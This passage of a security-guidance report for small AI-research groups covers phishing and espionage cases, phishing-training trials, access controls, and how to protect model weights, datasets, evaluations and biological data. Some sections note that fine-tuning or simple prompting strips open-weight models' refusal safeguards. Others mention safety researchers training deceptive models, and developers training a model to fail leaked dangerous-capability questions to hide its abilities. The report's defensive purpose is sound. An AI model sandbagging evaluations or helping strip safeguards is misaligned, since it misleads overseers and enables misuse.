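*NASA Investigators Expose a Chinese National Phishing for Defense Software*, by NASA's Office of Inspector General, dates the phishing scheme from January 2017 to December 2021. Song, a Chinese national, and unknown accomplices approached dozens of people, some of whom unwittingly broke export-control law by sending what Song asked for. Prosecutors charged Song in September 2024 with 14 counts of wire fraud and 14 of aggravated identity theft. Song has not been caught, so no court has tested the evidence.

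Stronger logins would not have stopped these transfers, because the people who sent the software were authorized to open it. An adapter could leave a university the same way if one of its researchers shared a link with someone posing as a collaborator. This is harder to guard against in academia, where researchers routinely send each other code and would resent having to treat every request as an attack.

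Investigators learned of the scheme after someone reported a Gmail account in the name of an established aerospace professor. Song had also raised other warning signs by asking for the same software several times without saying why. RSOC's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026), guidance from a security centre at the University of Texas, recommends confirming any unexpected request for code, data or documents through a second channel, such as a phone call. A call to the real colleague would have exposed the impostor, and a group of a dozen people could make such checks routine without buying anything.

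MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says that more than 100 academics with UK links worked on projects for a body that funds research on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) names the body as the China General Technology Research Institute. China rejects the allegation. If MI5 is right, the knowledge left through ordinary research projects, and the relevant safeguard would have been checking who funded them.

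### CrowdStrike's claim about AI theft

CrowdStrike (2026), another American security vendor, claimed in June that China-linked groups were stepping up espionage against technology companies to steal AI capabilities they could not build fast enough themselves. It attributed to these groups more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector between April 2025 and March 2026.

Elsewhere, CrowdStrike summarises the same research more cautiously, saying that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" because China wants to be technologically self-sufficient. So the published figures support the claim that Chinese groups often attack technology companies, but the motive of stealing AI is largely CrowdStrike's inference. Neither summary describes the theft of a particular model or mentions a university. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these attacks, which gives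 it a reason to prefer the bolder wording.

Some of the findings still matter for the start-up. One Chinese group tried passwords on accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations in several sectors. An attacker with that many targets is unlikely to skip a company because it is small. Money was also a more common motive than espionage. It was the motive in 65% of the operations in which CrowdStrike saw attackers working by hand inside technology companies' systems.

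### How much the campaigns have in common

The evidence for password theft in these campaigns is stronger than the evidence that spies targeted old, department-run servers, stayed for years or read email. UNC6508, UNK_MassTraction and TA419 all tried to steal passwords, and intruders used stolen logins to enter academic supercomputers in 2020. Outdated software clearly let attackers into the Roundcube servers and may have let them into the REDCap servers. Only the Roundcube servers are known to have belonged to departments, since Google does not say who ran the REDCap ones.

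The evidence that intruders stay in networks for long periods comes mainly from UNC6508. Proofpoint first saw the Roundcube attacks in May 2026 and disclosed them in July. Nobody has reported how long those intruders remained on any one server. Song's scheme lasted almost five years, but it did not depend on staying hidden inside a network.

UNC6508 collected email, and TA419 apparently wanted to do the same. In the Roundcube campaign, however, Proofpoint thinks the attackers probably targeted the mail server as a way into the rest of the university's network. It says Chinese groups have used mail servers this way before, whereas other attackers with similar methods mainly want the messages. A department would therefore have reason to update or retire its mail server even if it keeps nothing sensitive in its email.

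If a department moved to a large provider's hosted email, it would no longer have to update its own server. That would not have been enough to stop UNC6508, which abused a standard feature of cloud office software once it had an administrator's password. A small organisation that already uses hosted email should therefore protect its administrator accounts before it spends money on more elaborate defences.

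A small organisation also needs to be easy to warn. Google notified the organisations where it found UNC6508's malware, and Proofpoint worked with government and industry partners to alert the Roundcube victims it had identified. A 15-person nonprofit is unlikely to detect such intruders by itself, but it can publish a security contact address and make sure at least two people read the messages sent there.

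## Security habits and training in research organisations

Some of these campaigns succeeded because of something a person did, such as reusing a password on two systems or sending software to a supposed colleague. Security culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how people in an organisation handle security. Organisations usually try to improve it with training, but the best experiments find that common kinds of training change behaviour very little.

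### Measuring a security culture

The cheapest way to measure security habits is to survey staff on whether security matters to them and whether they would report a suspicious email. Their answers are a poor guide to how they behave. Most people know which answer their employer wants, and the survey has them thinking about security, which they are not doing when a real phishing email arrives.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports that employees interviewed in several studies spoke well of phishing exercises and said they learned from them. But when the researchers timed training sessions at a large American health system, more than half ended within ten seconds. Like interviews, quizzes can overstate the benefit of training. People in laboratory studies score better after training, but at the health system, those who had recently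 finished the annual course clicked on as many fake phishing emails as those who had taken it long before.

Simulated phishing measures what people do, but the result depends heavily on the email. At the health system, 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. An IT specialist at a British secondary school told DSIT that the share of staff fooled had been falling until a convincing payroll email raised it from 5% to 17%. A security manager could therefore make results appear to improve just by sending emails that are easier to spot.

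A click is also less serious than a stolen password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed phishing simulations at a large research university, where staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails but submitted login details in only 3.0% of the cases where the fake site asked for them. At a 15-person nonprofit, click counts are too small to mean much, since a drop from three to one could easily be luck.

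Interviews can show why people work around a rule if the interviewer talks to those people. All 14 of DSIT's interviewees in education were IT or cyber specialists, who could describe researchers' bad habits but not the researchers' reasons for them.

A small team can learn more from records its work already produces, such as which accounts lack a second login step, how long former members' accounts stay open and who can open the folder that holds an adapter. These checks cover everyone and need no statistics, but they miss anything that happens outside the team's systems, including copies on personal laptops.

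Fewer British universities seem to be testing their staff's security awareness, for instance with mock phishing. The share that had done so fell from 94% in DSIT's 2024/2025 survey to 71% a year later. The samples contained only 32 and 49 universities, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 8 to 38 percentage points, and DSIT treats such changes as indicative only. DSIT suggests that pressure on budgets and staff time may be responsible. The fall in testing is weak evidence of how much training staff receive, since 92% of universities still ran training or awareness sessions.

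### What phishing training achieves

Ho and colleagues ran the strongest trial, at UC San Diego Health, which is part of a large research university. It sent 19,789 employees eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing between January and October 2023. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. When employees clicked on a fake phishing link, four groups saw different training pages and the control group saw only an error message. The researchers also varied the order of the emails so that they would not mistake a month of easy-to-spot emails for an effect of training.

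On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

An attacker may need only one stolen password. If an attacker emails everyone at the 15-person evaluator, and each person independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one person clicks is 79%. If training lowers the individual chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one person clicks is still 73%.

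Part of the explanation is that people completed only 24% of the training sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than others offered the same exercise, but people who choose to finish may be more careful to begin with. The trial could also have missed some benefit, because the error page may have alerted some of the control group and the researchers did not study whether training led people to report suspicious emails sooner.

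A second randomised study found no significant benefit from training. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company to a lecture course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training, then sent them a single simulated phishing email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. But the control group had only 462 people, so the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, and the study can't rule out a benefit as small as the one found in San Diego.

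It also shows why early results deserve caution. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster apparently based on part of the same project, stated that interactive training had raised reporting by 37%. In the full study, 9.9% of the interactive training group reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, and the difference was not significant.

The evidence from universities is weaker. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Back and Guerette of 2,000 employees at an American research university. Employees who had completed awareness training were more likely to click on a phishing link than those who had not. However, the researchers had not properly randomised the groups, and up to six months may have passed between the training and the test.

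Hydari and colleagues had far more data, covering 19,341 university staff, including academics, and 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020, but they did not run a trial. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so they could not be compared with people who clicked but got no training. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for others. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, they estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase nearly disappeared when the page combined an appeal to emotions or simple rules of thumb with a request to report suspicious messages.

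In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report much larger improvements. For a year, they followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

Tóth and colleagues argue that compulsory training works where voluntary training had failed. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), the best-known study of voluntary training, found that 801 people in the trained group fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. But Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, and the share of recipients who fell for their emails ranged from zero to 36% depending on the email, so some of the improvement could have come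 from the choice of emails.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of those who fell for one email never fell for another, but this does not show that training helped. Each person received about ten emails, with an average failure rate of 5%. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, nearly 80% of those who fell for one would not have fallen for another, even without training.

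In a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), neither making training compulsory nor offering rewards helped, according to Ho and colleagues. Training produced a small improvement, but people who received only an email warning of consequences for further failures did just as well. Much of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists, which a short message can do at almost no cost.

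### Spending on training or on technical controls

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money will probably get more from technical measures than from training, especially from hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Their trial did not test this comparison, but their judgement is sound because both tools check the web address and so still work when a person is tired or in a hurry. A small organisation should pay for these tools before it buys a phishing-simulation service.

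Some training will remain necessary, if only because a funder, insurer or regulator demands it. An inexpensive annual course is enough to meet that demand. Technical controls also can't stop an authorised person from sending a file to an impostor, as happened in the aerospace software case, so it would make sense to spend half an hour with each new member on the few mistakes that matter most in that group, such as sharing test questions or answering an unexpected request for weights. None of these trials tested that kind of training, but it costs little.

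### How researchers work

Academics are expected to share data, code and methods, and a security rule can look like a breach of that duty. In practice they share less than they promise, which is another case of stated attitudes failing to predict conduct. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that offered it on request, and received it for fewer than 7%. This suggests that a group could withhold a hazardous adapter without departing much from how academics already behave.

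Turnover is a less visible problem. If the university group has 12 members who each stay four years, three leave every year, and after five years former members outnumber current ones. Any former member may still have a working account or a copy of the data. Newcomers are a risk too. In the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of those who fell for simulated phishing.

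Visiting scholars arrive for a few months, often with their own laptops. If another institution employs them, the host's personnel department may have no leaving date to act on, and their accounts then stay open unless someone in the group remembers to close them.

Universities have little control over the devices people use. In DSIT's survey, 20% of universities allowed access only from devices they owned, compared with 66% of businesses. Buying a laptop for every visitor would be expensive, but a research group can keep sensitive files on a server and block downloads to personal machines.

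Research groups are tempted to share accounts because a training run may last for days, and a common login lets one student restart it while the student who started it is asleep. But if someone copies a file, the group can't tell from the logs who did it, because they record only the shared account. Giving each person a separate account with permission to manage the same jobs would be just as convenient.

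Central IT staff often can't enforce such changes. DSIT's interviewees described people determined to install their own software, and said that the autonomy of finance, personnel and student registry departments could be a significant weakness in larger institutions. Research groups can be at least as independent, since they often bring in their own money and buy their own equipment.

Security work also does little for an academic career. Appointment committees count papers and grants, and a student who spends a week closing old accounts has one less week to work on their thesis. A professor could make this work part of a paid post, or credit it the same way as maintaining the group's software.

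Incentives are a problem in industry as well. *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people who build machine-learning systems. It found that a lack of institutional motivation, difficulty in judging the risk and competing goals discouraged people from defending their models. The interviews were about attacks that manipulate models, and there seems to be no comparable study of how AI researchers store and share weights. Thiergart's remark that researchers at some developers kept weights on laptops suggests that academics are not unusual.

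Some resistance to strict security is reasonable. Researchers have to wait for approval before an experiment and have fewer colleagues to discuss it with. If a group applies such restrictions to harmless public models, its members will learn to work around the rules, including when they handle files that need protection.

### Vetting, nationality and access

Technical controls are least able to stop people with legitimate access. British colleges and universities report unauthorised access by their own staff and students more often than by outsiders. Governments have responded with research-security policies to prevent foreign states from improperly obtaining research, some of which single out particular countries.

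The case for considering nationality in security decisions is that states behave differently. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a researcher with relatives in China could come under pressure without any wish to spy. A university can't assess this risk alone, and a security service may have evidence that it cannot publish. Britain requires researchers from many countries to obtain clearance before they work on certain sensitive technologies. A 2020 US proclamation was narrower than a ban on a nationality, because it barred only Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion strategy.

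The harm to innocent researchers is better documented than the benefit. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) examined 77 of its cases for *MIT Technology Review* in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted by then. In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors alleged undisclosed ties to China but not theft of secrets.

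A programme aimed at China would probably charge many people with Chinese connections, so the 88% figure does not prove bias. The department ended the programme in 2022. It said it had found no sign that prejudice had driven prosecutions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

That perception had consequences. Xie, Lin and colleagues (*Caught in the crossfire*, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Most also thought it had become harder to recruit top international students. The sample was not random, so frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic also disrupted recruitment. Even if the true figures were half as high, the loss would matter in AI, where researchers with first degrees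 from China make up a large share of leading scientists at American institutions.

Nationality is also a weak filter. If one in every 1,000 applicants from some country would pass material to its government, a ban would turn away 999 harmless people for each one it stopped. It would not stop the intruders in the REDCap and Roundcube campaigns, who never needed a job at the universities they attacked, or North Korean IT workers who apply under stolen identities, often American ones. Verifying every remote recruit's identity would be more useful.

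Under role-based access, everyone goes through the same identity check and answers the same questions about outside jobs and funding, regardless of origin. Each person's access then depends on their task and ends when the task does. Unlike a nationality rule, tying access to tasks also limits what an outsider can reach with a stolen password.

Role-based access has weaknesses. Someone whose work requires access to the weights can still copy them, for money or under pressure, so the most sensitive files also need logs and a second person's approval. A manager could apply neutral rules unevenly, for example by questioning only Chinese applicants closely about their funding. Some export-control and immigration rules do depend on nationality, and an organisation must follow them for the material and posts they cover, but it need not extend them to the rest of its work. For a small organisation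 that cannot gather its own intelligence on threats, role-based access is a better starting point than restrictions based on nationality, because it covers more kinds of attack and drives away fewer good researchers.

### Habits for a small team

A group of a dozen people can adopt all the following habits without hiring anyone, and can check each one in an hour or less.

| Habit | Default that makes it easy | How to check it |
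|---|---|---|
| Every sensitive file has a named owner and a deputy | New folders are private until the owner adds someone | Every three months, compare the list of people who can open the folder with those who need it |
| People report suspicious messages and their own mistakes without blame | One button or address, which two people read | Send a test report and time the reply |
| Everyone who leaves goes through the same checklist | Accounts for students, visitors and contractors expire on a set date | Pick three former members and look for active accounts, API keys and shared links |
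| Nobody sends sensitive files in reply to an unexpected request | Links open only for named people, and the owner phones the requester first | Review who received links in the past month |
| Everyone uses a password manager and a hardware key | The group sets up both on a new member's first day | List the accounts that still allow login without a key |

The owner should be someone who works with the file, because an administrator may not know how sensitive it is. The departure checklist also has to include transferring ownership, or files will stay assigned to people who have left.

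Fast reporting can protect people who have not yet opened a message. In the study by Rozema and Davis, 17 simulated emails drew both reports and clicks, and someone reported 9 of them before anyone clicked. For those nine, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, so a report helps only if somebody reads it promptly and can warn the others or remove the message. *Phishing your staff*, guidance from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, recommends a simple reporting button and feedback to everyone who uses it.

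Punishment can discourage people from reporting mistakes. Some of the institutions that DSIT interviewed had become quicker to ban students and disable accounts after questionable behaviour. That may deter carelessness, but a student who enters a password on a fake site and expects a ban has a reason to stay quiet while the attacker uses it. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results in phishing simulations would not affect their employment. A small team can make the same promise about honest mistakes and still act against deliberate theft or repeated refusal to follow the rules.

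A month without reports may mean that people have stopped looking or are afraid to speak up. The team leader can make speaking up easier by reporting their own mistakes. If several people ask for an exception to the same rule, the rule's owner should find out what they are trying to do and give them a safe way to do it before they start using personal accounts instead.

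## Deciding which weights, data and evaluations need protection

Named owners, private folders and access reviews take time, and a team that applies them to every file will soon stop applying them carefully. It first has to decide which files matter. Four questions settle most cases:

1. What could a thief do with the item that public material does not already allow?
2. For how long will that be true?
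3. Can the organisation undo the loss?
4. What does protection cost the research?

The answers determine whether each item is open, internal or restricted. Anyone may see an open item. Anyone in the organisation can use an internal item through their own account, but they may not post it publicly or forward it. A restricted item stays on a server that logs access. Only named people can open it, and copying it requires a second person's approval.

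If a thief would gain nothing from an item, it is classed as open and the team can skip the remaining questions. If the gain would be small, short-lived or easy to reverse, the internal level is enough. The restricted level is for items whose theft could not be undone and could contribute to serious harm or expose another organisation's secrets.

How much protection an item needs depends on what a thief could do with it that they couldn't do already. Asking only whether it is dangerous doesn't help much, because almost anything about viruses or hacking is dangerous in some sense, including library books. A collection of public facts can still need protection, because a hundred facts that an expert has selected and corrected can be more useful to a thief than the separate facts, and may save months of work.

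Besides costing money, protection makes collaborators wait longer for restricted data and prevents other scientists from checking results that depend on it. If these drawbacks are too great, a team can often protect only part of an item, for example by publishing how a test works but withholding the answers. It can also delete material that nobody needs any more, which is easier than guarding it.

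### Weights

A copy of an open-weight model needs integrity, meaning that nobody can alter it unnoticed, even though it doesn't need to be secret. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of stealing or altering weights. On a shared cluster, an altered copy could spoil months of experiments. To detect changes, a lab can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the publisher lists, which takes minutes and costs nothing.

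An unreleased model needs both secrecy and integrity. So does a version of a closed model with reduced safeguards, because anyone who stole it would get abilities that the developer otherwise offers only with filters and monitoring.

There is less reason to protect a reduced-safeguard version of a public model, since anyone with the public model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Prompting or other simple techniques may also be enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells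 competing closed models, but AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its own tests of recent open-weight models.

### How long secrecy is worth paying for

Keeping a model secret prevents misuse only until an equally capable model is public. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough estimate of how long secrecy is useful.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a common index of test scores. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November,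 and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other estimates of the lag in general ability fall in the same range. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can handle. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months.

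For cyberattack skills, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. By late September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited its release, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyber exploits on its own. Barry uses Epoch AI's index to estimate a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

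All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, but the difference could also arise because the private tests measure different skills.

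A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by three to seven months, or ten to be cautious. If the start-up finishes a model that matches the best closed model of two months ago, open-weight models should catch up in one to five months, or eight to be cautious. If the start-up's model is already weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro at everything, a thief who wants a capable model would do better to download Kimi. The start-up may still want to keep its weights from competitors for years, but that is a business decision and can have its own budget.

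The published lags start from a closed model's public release, so the evaluator has to add time for unreleased models. If it tests a model two months before launch, secrecy could matter for two months longer.

A few months can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while only they had access to it. Defences against biological threats usually take longer to prepare than software fixes, which is a reason to use the cautious figure for models with unusual biological skills.

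None of the estimates measures biological skills separately, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. A team should therefore use the lag to schedule a review of an item's level, and lower the level only after comparing the item with the models that are public by then.

### Fine-tuning data and adapters

An adapter has to be judged together with the model it fits, because it may be nearly worthless to a thief if it fits a weak public model but valuable if it fits a strong one. The data used to train it is often easier to judge because people can read it.

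Data that only teaches a public model to stop refusing requests needs less protection than its purpose suggests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) cites several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undid such safeguards at negligible cost, so a thief would save little by stealing the data or the resulting adapter. Internal is the right level for both, since publishing them would still save some people the work of making their own.

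Fine-tuning examples do need protection if they contain detailed, correct answers to dangerous questions. A model fine-tuned on those answers gains knowledge as well as willingness to answer, and a thief could read them directly. The team should restrict such data, or replace the answers with harmless ones if the experiment is only about refusals.

Teaching a model hazardous knowledge that was left out of its training data takes far more fine-tuning than undoing its refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models whose developers had removed hazardous biology from the training data from the start. According to Maiwald and colleagues, restoring the lost performance of a model with 6.9 billion weights took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. They estimate that this would still cost less than $100 today, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset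 and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Because computing is so cheap, getting the dataset is an attacker's main obstacle. A university group that has paid virologists to write thousands of expert answers should protect those answers, whose theft it can't undo, more carefully than any single adapter it trains on them.

A model can also reveal some of its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines whether someone who sees only the outputs of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, can recover sequences from its training data. Until a team has tested for this, it should give an adapter at least the same protection level as the most sensitive data used to train it.

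Safety researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, for example by deceiving users, to study how to detect such behavior. Most such models that a university could afford to train are small, and a thief would gain little from one. The greater danger is that a colleague mistakes it for a normal model and builds on it. A clear warning in the file name and a separate folder reduce that risk, and the model can often be open once the paper is published. The training data needs a higher level of protection if the same examples would make a much more capable model behave dangerously, or if they contain hazardous instructions.

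### Evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation may contain hazardous content, answers that would spoil the test if they leaked, and results that show which model is dangerous. A team should classify each of these separately, because a leak can ruin a test even when its content is harmless.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a restricted benchmark that measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety developed it along with a related test on human pathogens, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The July 2026 version of VCT has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the questions could still aid harmful as well as legitimate work.

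A thief who wanted laboratory advice would gain less from VCT's answers now than a few years ago. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that Meta's Code World Model performed roughly as well as human experts on VCT and the pathogen test, and no better than other open models. The comparison with experts probably understates the models' ability because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each expert answered only questions suited to their expertise. But the answer key would still give a thief the correct answers to the questions that public models get wrong.

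Contamination is the stronger reason to keep VCT private. If a model memorises the answers to ten text questions it would otherwise miss, its score on the 107-question set rises by about nine percentage points, which could make a harmless model look dangerous. A developer could also hide a dangerous model's abilities by training it to refuse or fail the leaked questions while still answering similar ones. Such test results affect how companies release models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

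Many benchmarks carry a canary string, a unique piece of random text in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. Adding a canary is free, but it works only if developers look for it. The string is also lost if someone copies a question without it, translates the question or posts a screenshot. A canary doesn't stop a thief from reading the answers.

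A private test set gives better protection, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the evaluator's scores. The questions also reach the developer's servers whenever the evaluator tests a hosted model, so the set becomes less private with use.

An evaluator can reduce both problems by publishing a few harmless sample questions, using most of the set for regular testing, and keeping a reserve that it runs only on its own machines. If an open-weight model does much better on the regular questions than on equally hard reserve questions, the regular questions have probably leaked. This check is weak when the sets are small. With 100 questions in each set and a model that gets about half right, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the difference is at least about 14 percentage points.

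Some evaluation material is more sensitive than the tests themselves. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio gave AI companies training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which the companies used to filter training data. An attacker who obtained a detailed list would learn which subjects experts worry about most. A list that names only broad fields would reveal little, so the protection a list needs depends on how specific it is.

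Evaluation results are harder to classify because withholding them can harm the public. A score showing that an open-weight model is unusually good at virology can alert governments and laboratories to the risk, but it can also help an attacker choose which model to download. Evaluators already publish many such scores. According to Mueller and Donoughe, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in documents about their models, and AISI named the open-weight models with the strongest cyber skills.

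Publishing overall scores for released models is therefore a sensible default. The evaluator should withhold transcripts of dangerous answers and details of which requests got past the model's safeguards. Scores for an unreleased model should stay restricted until the developer releases it, since a thief could use them to work out which company's model is most worth stealing. If the evaluator finds a serious danger in an open-weight model, it can warn governments and the developer shortly before it publishes, though nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded.

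### Biological models

Small organisations that work with language models mostly adapt what larger companies have built. In biology, universities and nonprofits build some of the leading models themselves and usually publish the weights. The lag between closed and open-weight language models is therefore a poor estimate of how long a biology model would stay secret. If the biology institute has the best model of its kind, its secrecy lasts until somebody else repeats the work, which could take months or years.

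Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The exclusion let the developers publish a useful model without the most worrying capability, provided that nobody could easily add it later.

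Several researchers have since tested this. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on genetic sequences from human-infecting viruses. The model got better at predicting sequences it had not seen from such viruses, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. But nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 without the exclusion, so the experiment can't show how much of the missing ability came back.

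Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training matching models with and without viral data. They used ESM-2, a design for models that learn from protein sequences, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing the viral data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of that loss came from retroviruses, and for other viral families it was small or uncertain.

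Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored the lost performance at every size. Even in the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, but if a much larger model cost a hundred times as much, the total would still be under $8,000. That is within the budget of a professional opportunist on RAND's scale, who can spend up to $10,000 on one operation.

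This is good evidence that filtering alone is a weak safeguard when the missing data is public. It is weaker evidence about real-world danger, because producing a virus takes much more than predicting a mutation's effect. The experiments also used protein models much smaller than the largest language models. The institute should fine-tune its own filtered model before release to see which capabilities return. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests that compare a model's predictions about viral sequences, mutations and virulence before and after fine-tuning.

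The same findings make new data worth protecting. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which classify data by what a model could learn from it. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
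|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers most biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
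| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Advance screening, and closer monitoring in a trusted research environment |

A trusted research environment lets approved users run their code on data without removing it, and only checked results can leave. Bloomfield and colleagues would also prevent users from exporting the weights of models trained there on highly hazardous data.

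The proposal applies only to newly created data, which fits the comparison with public material. Restricting access to a viral genome that has been in public databases for years would burden researchers without hindering a thief. But if the institute measures how hundreds of mutations affect the spread of a human virus, the results may exist nowhere else, and the institute should restrict them from the first day. It could also decide not to run the experiment.

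Other proposals control the tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) ties access to the risk each tool poses. A tool that predicts how easily a new virus spreads could help vaccine developers or someone designing a worse variant. The framework also tries to preserve fair access for legitimate researchers, as *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes in a comparison of the two approaches. The institute could combine them by publishing a general model and asking users of a specialised virus tool to identify themselves. In Axios's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, similarly argued that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously.

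These levels are still proposals, and where the lines should fall is uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for giving models dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, restricting measurements would achieve less and the levels would need revision. NTI also considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range.

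Bloomfield and colleagues say that trusted research environments are expensive and want the US Congress to fund a shared one so that small labs can comply. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the problem of emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on pathogens that cause a significant, ongoing outbreak. That would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but quick sharing matters most in the first days, when they may not have recognised it yet. An institute that restricts virus data should therefore decide in advance who can release it in an emergency, and name a deputy.

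### A worked inventory

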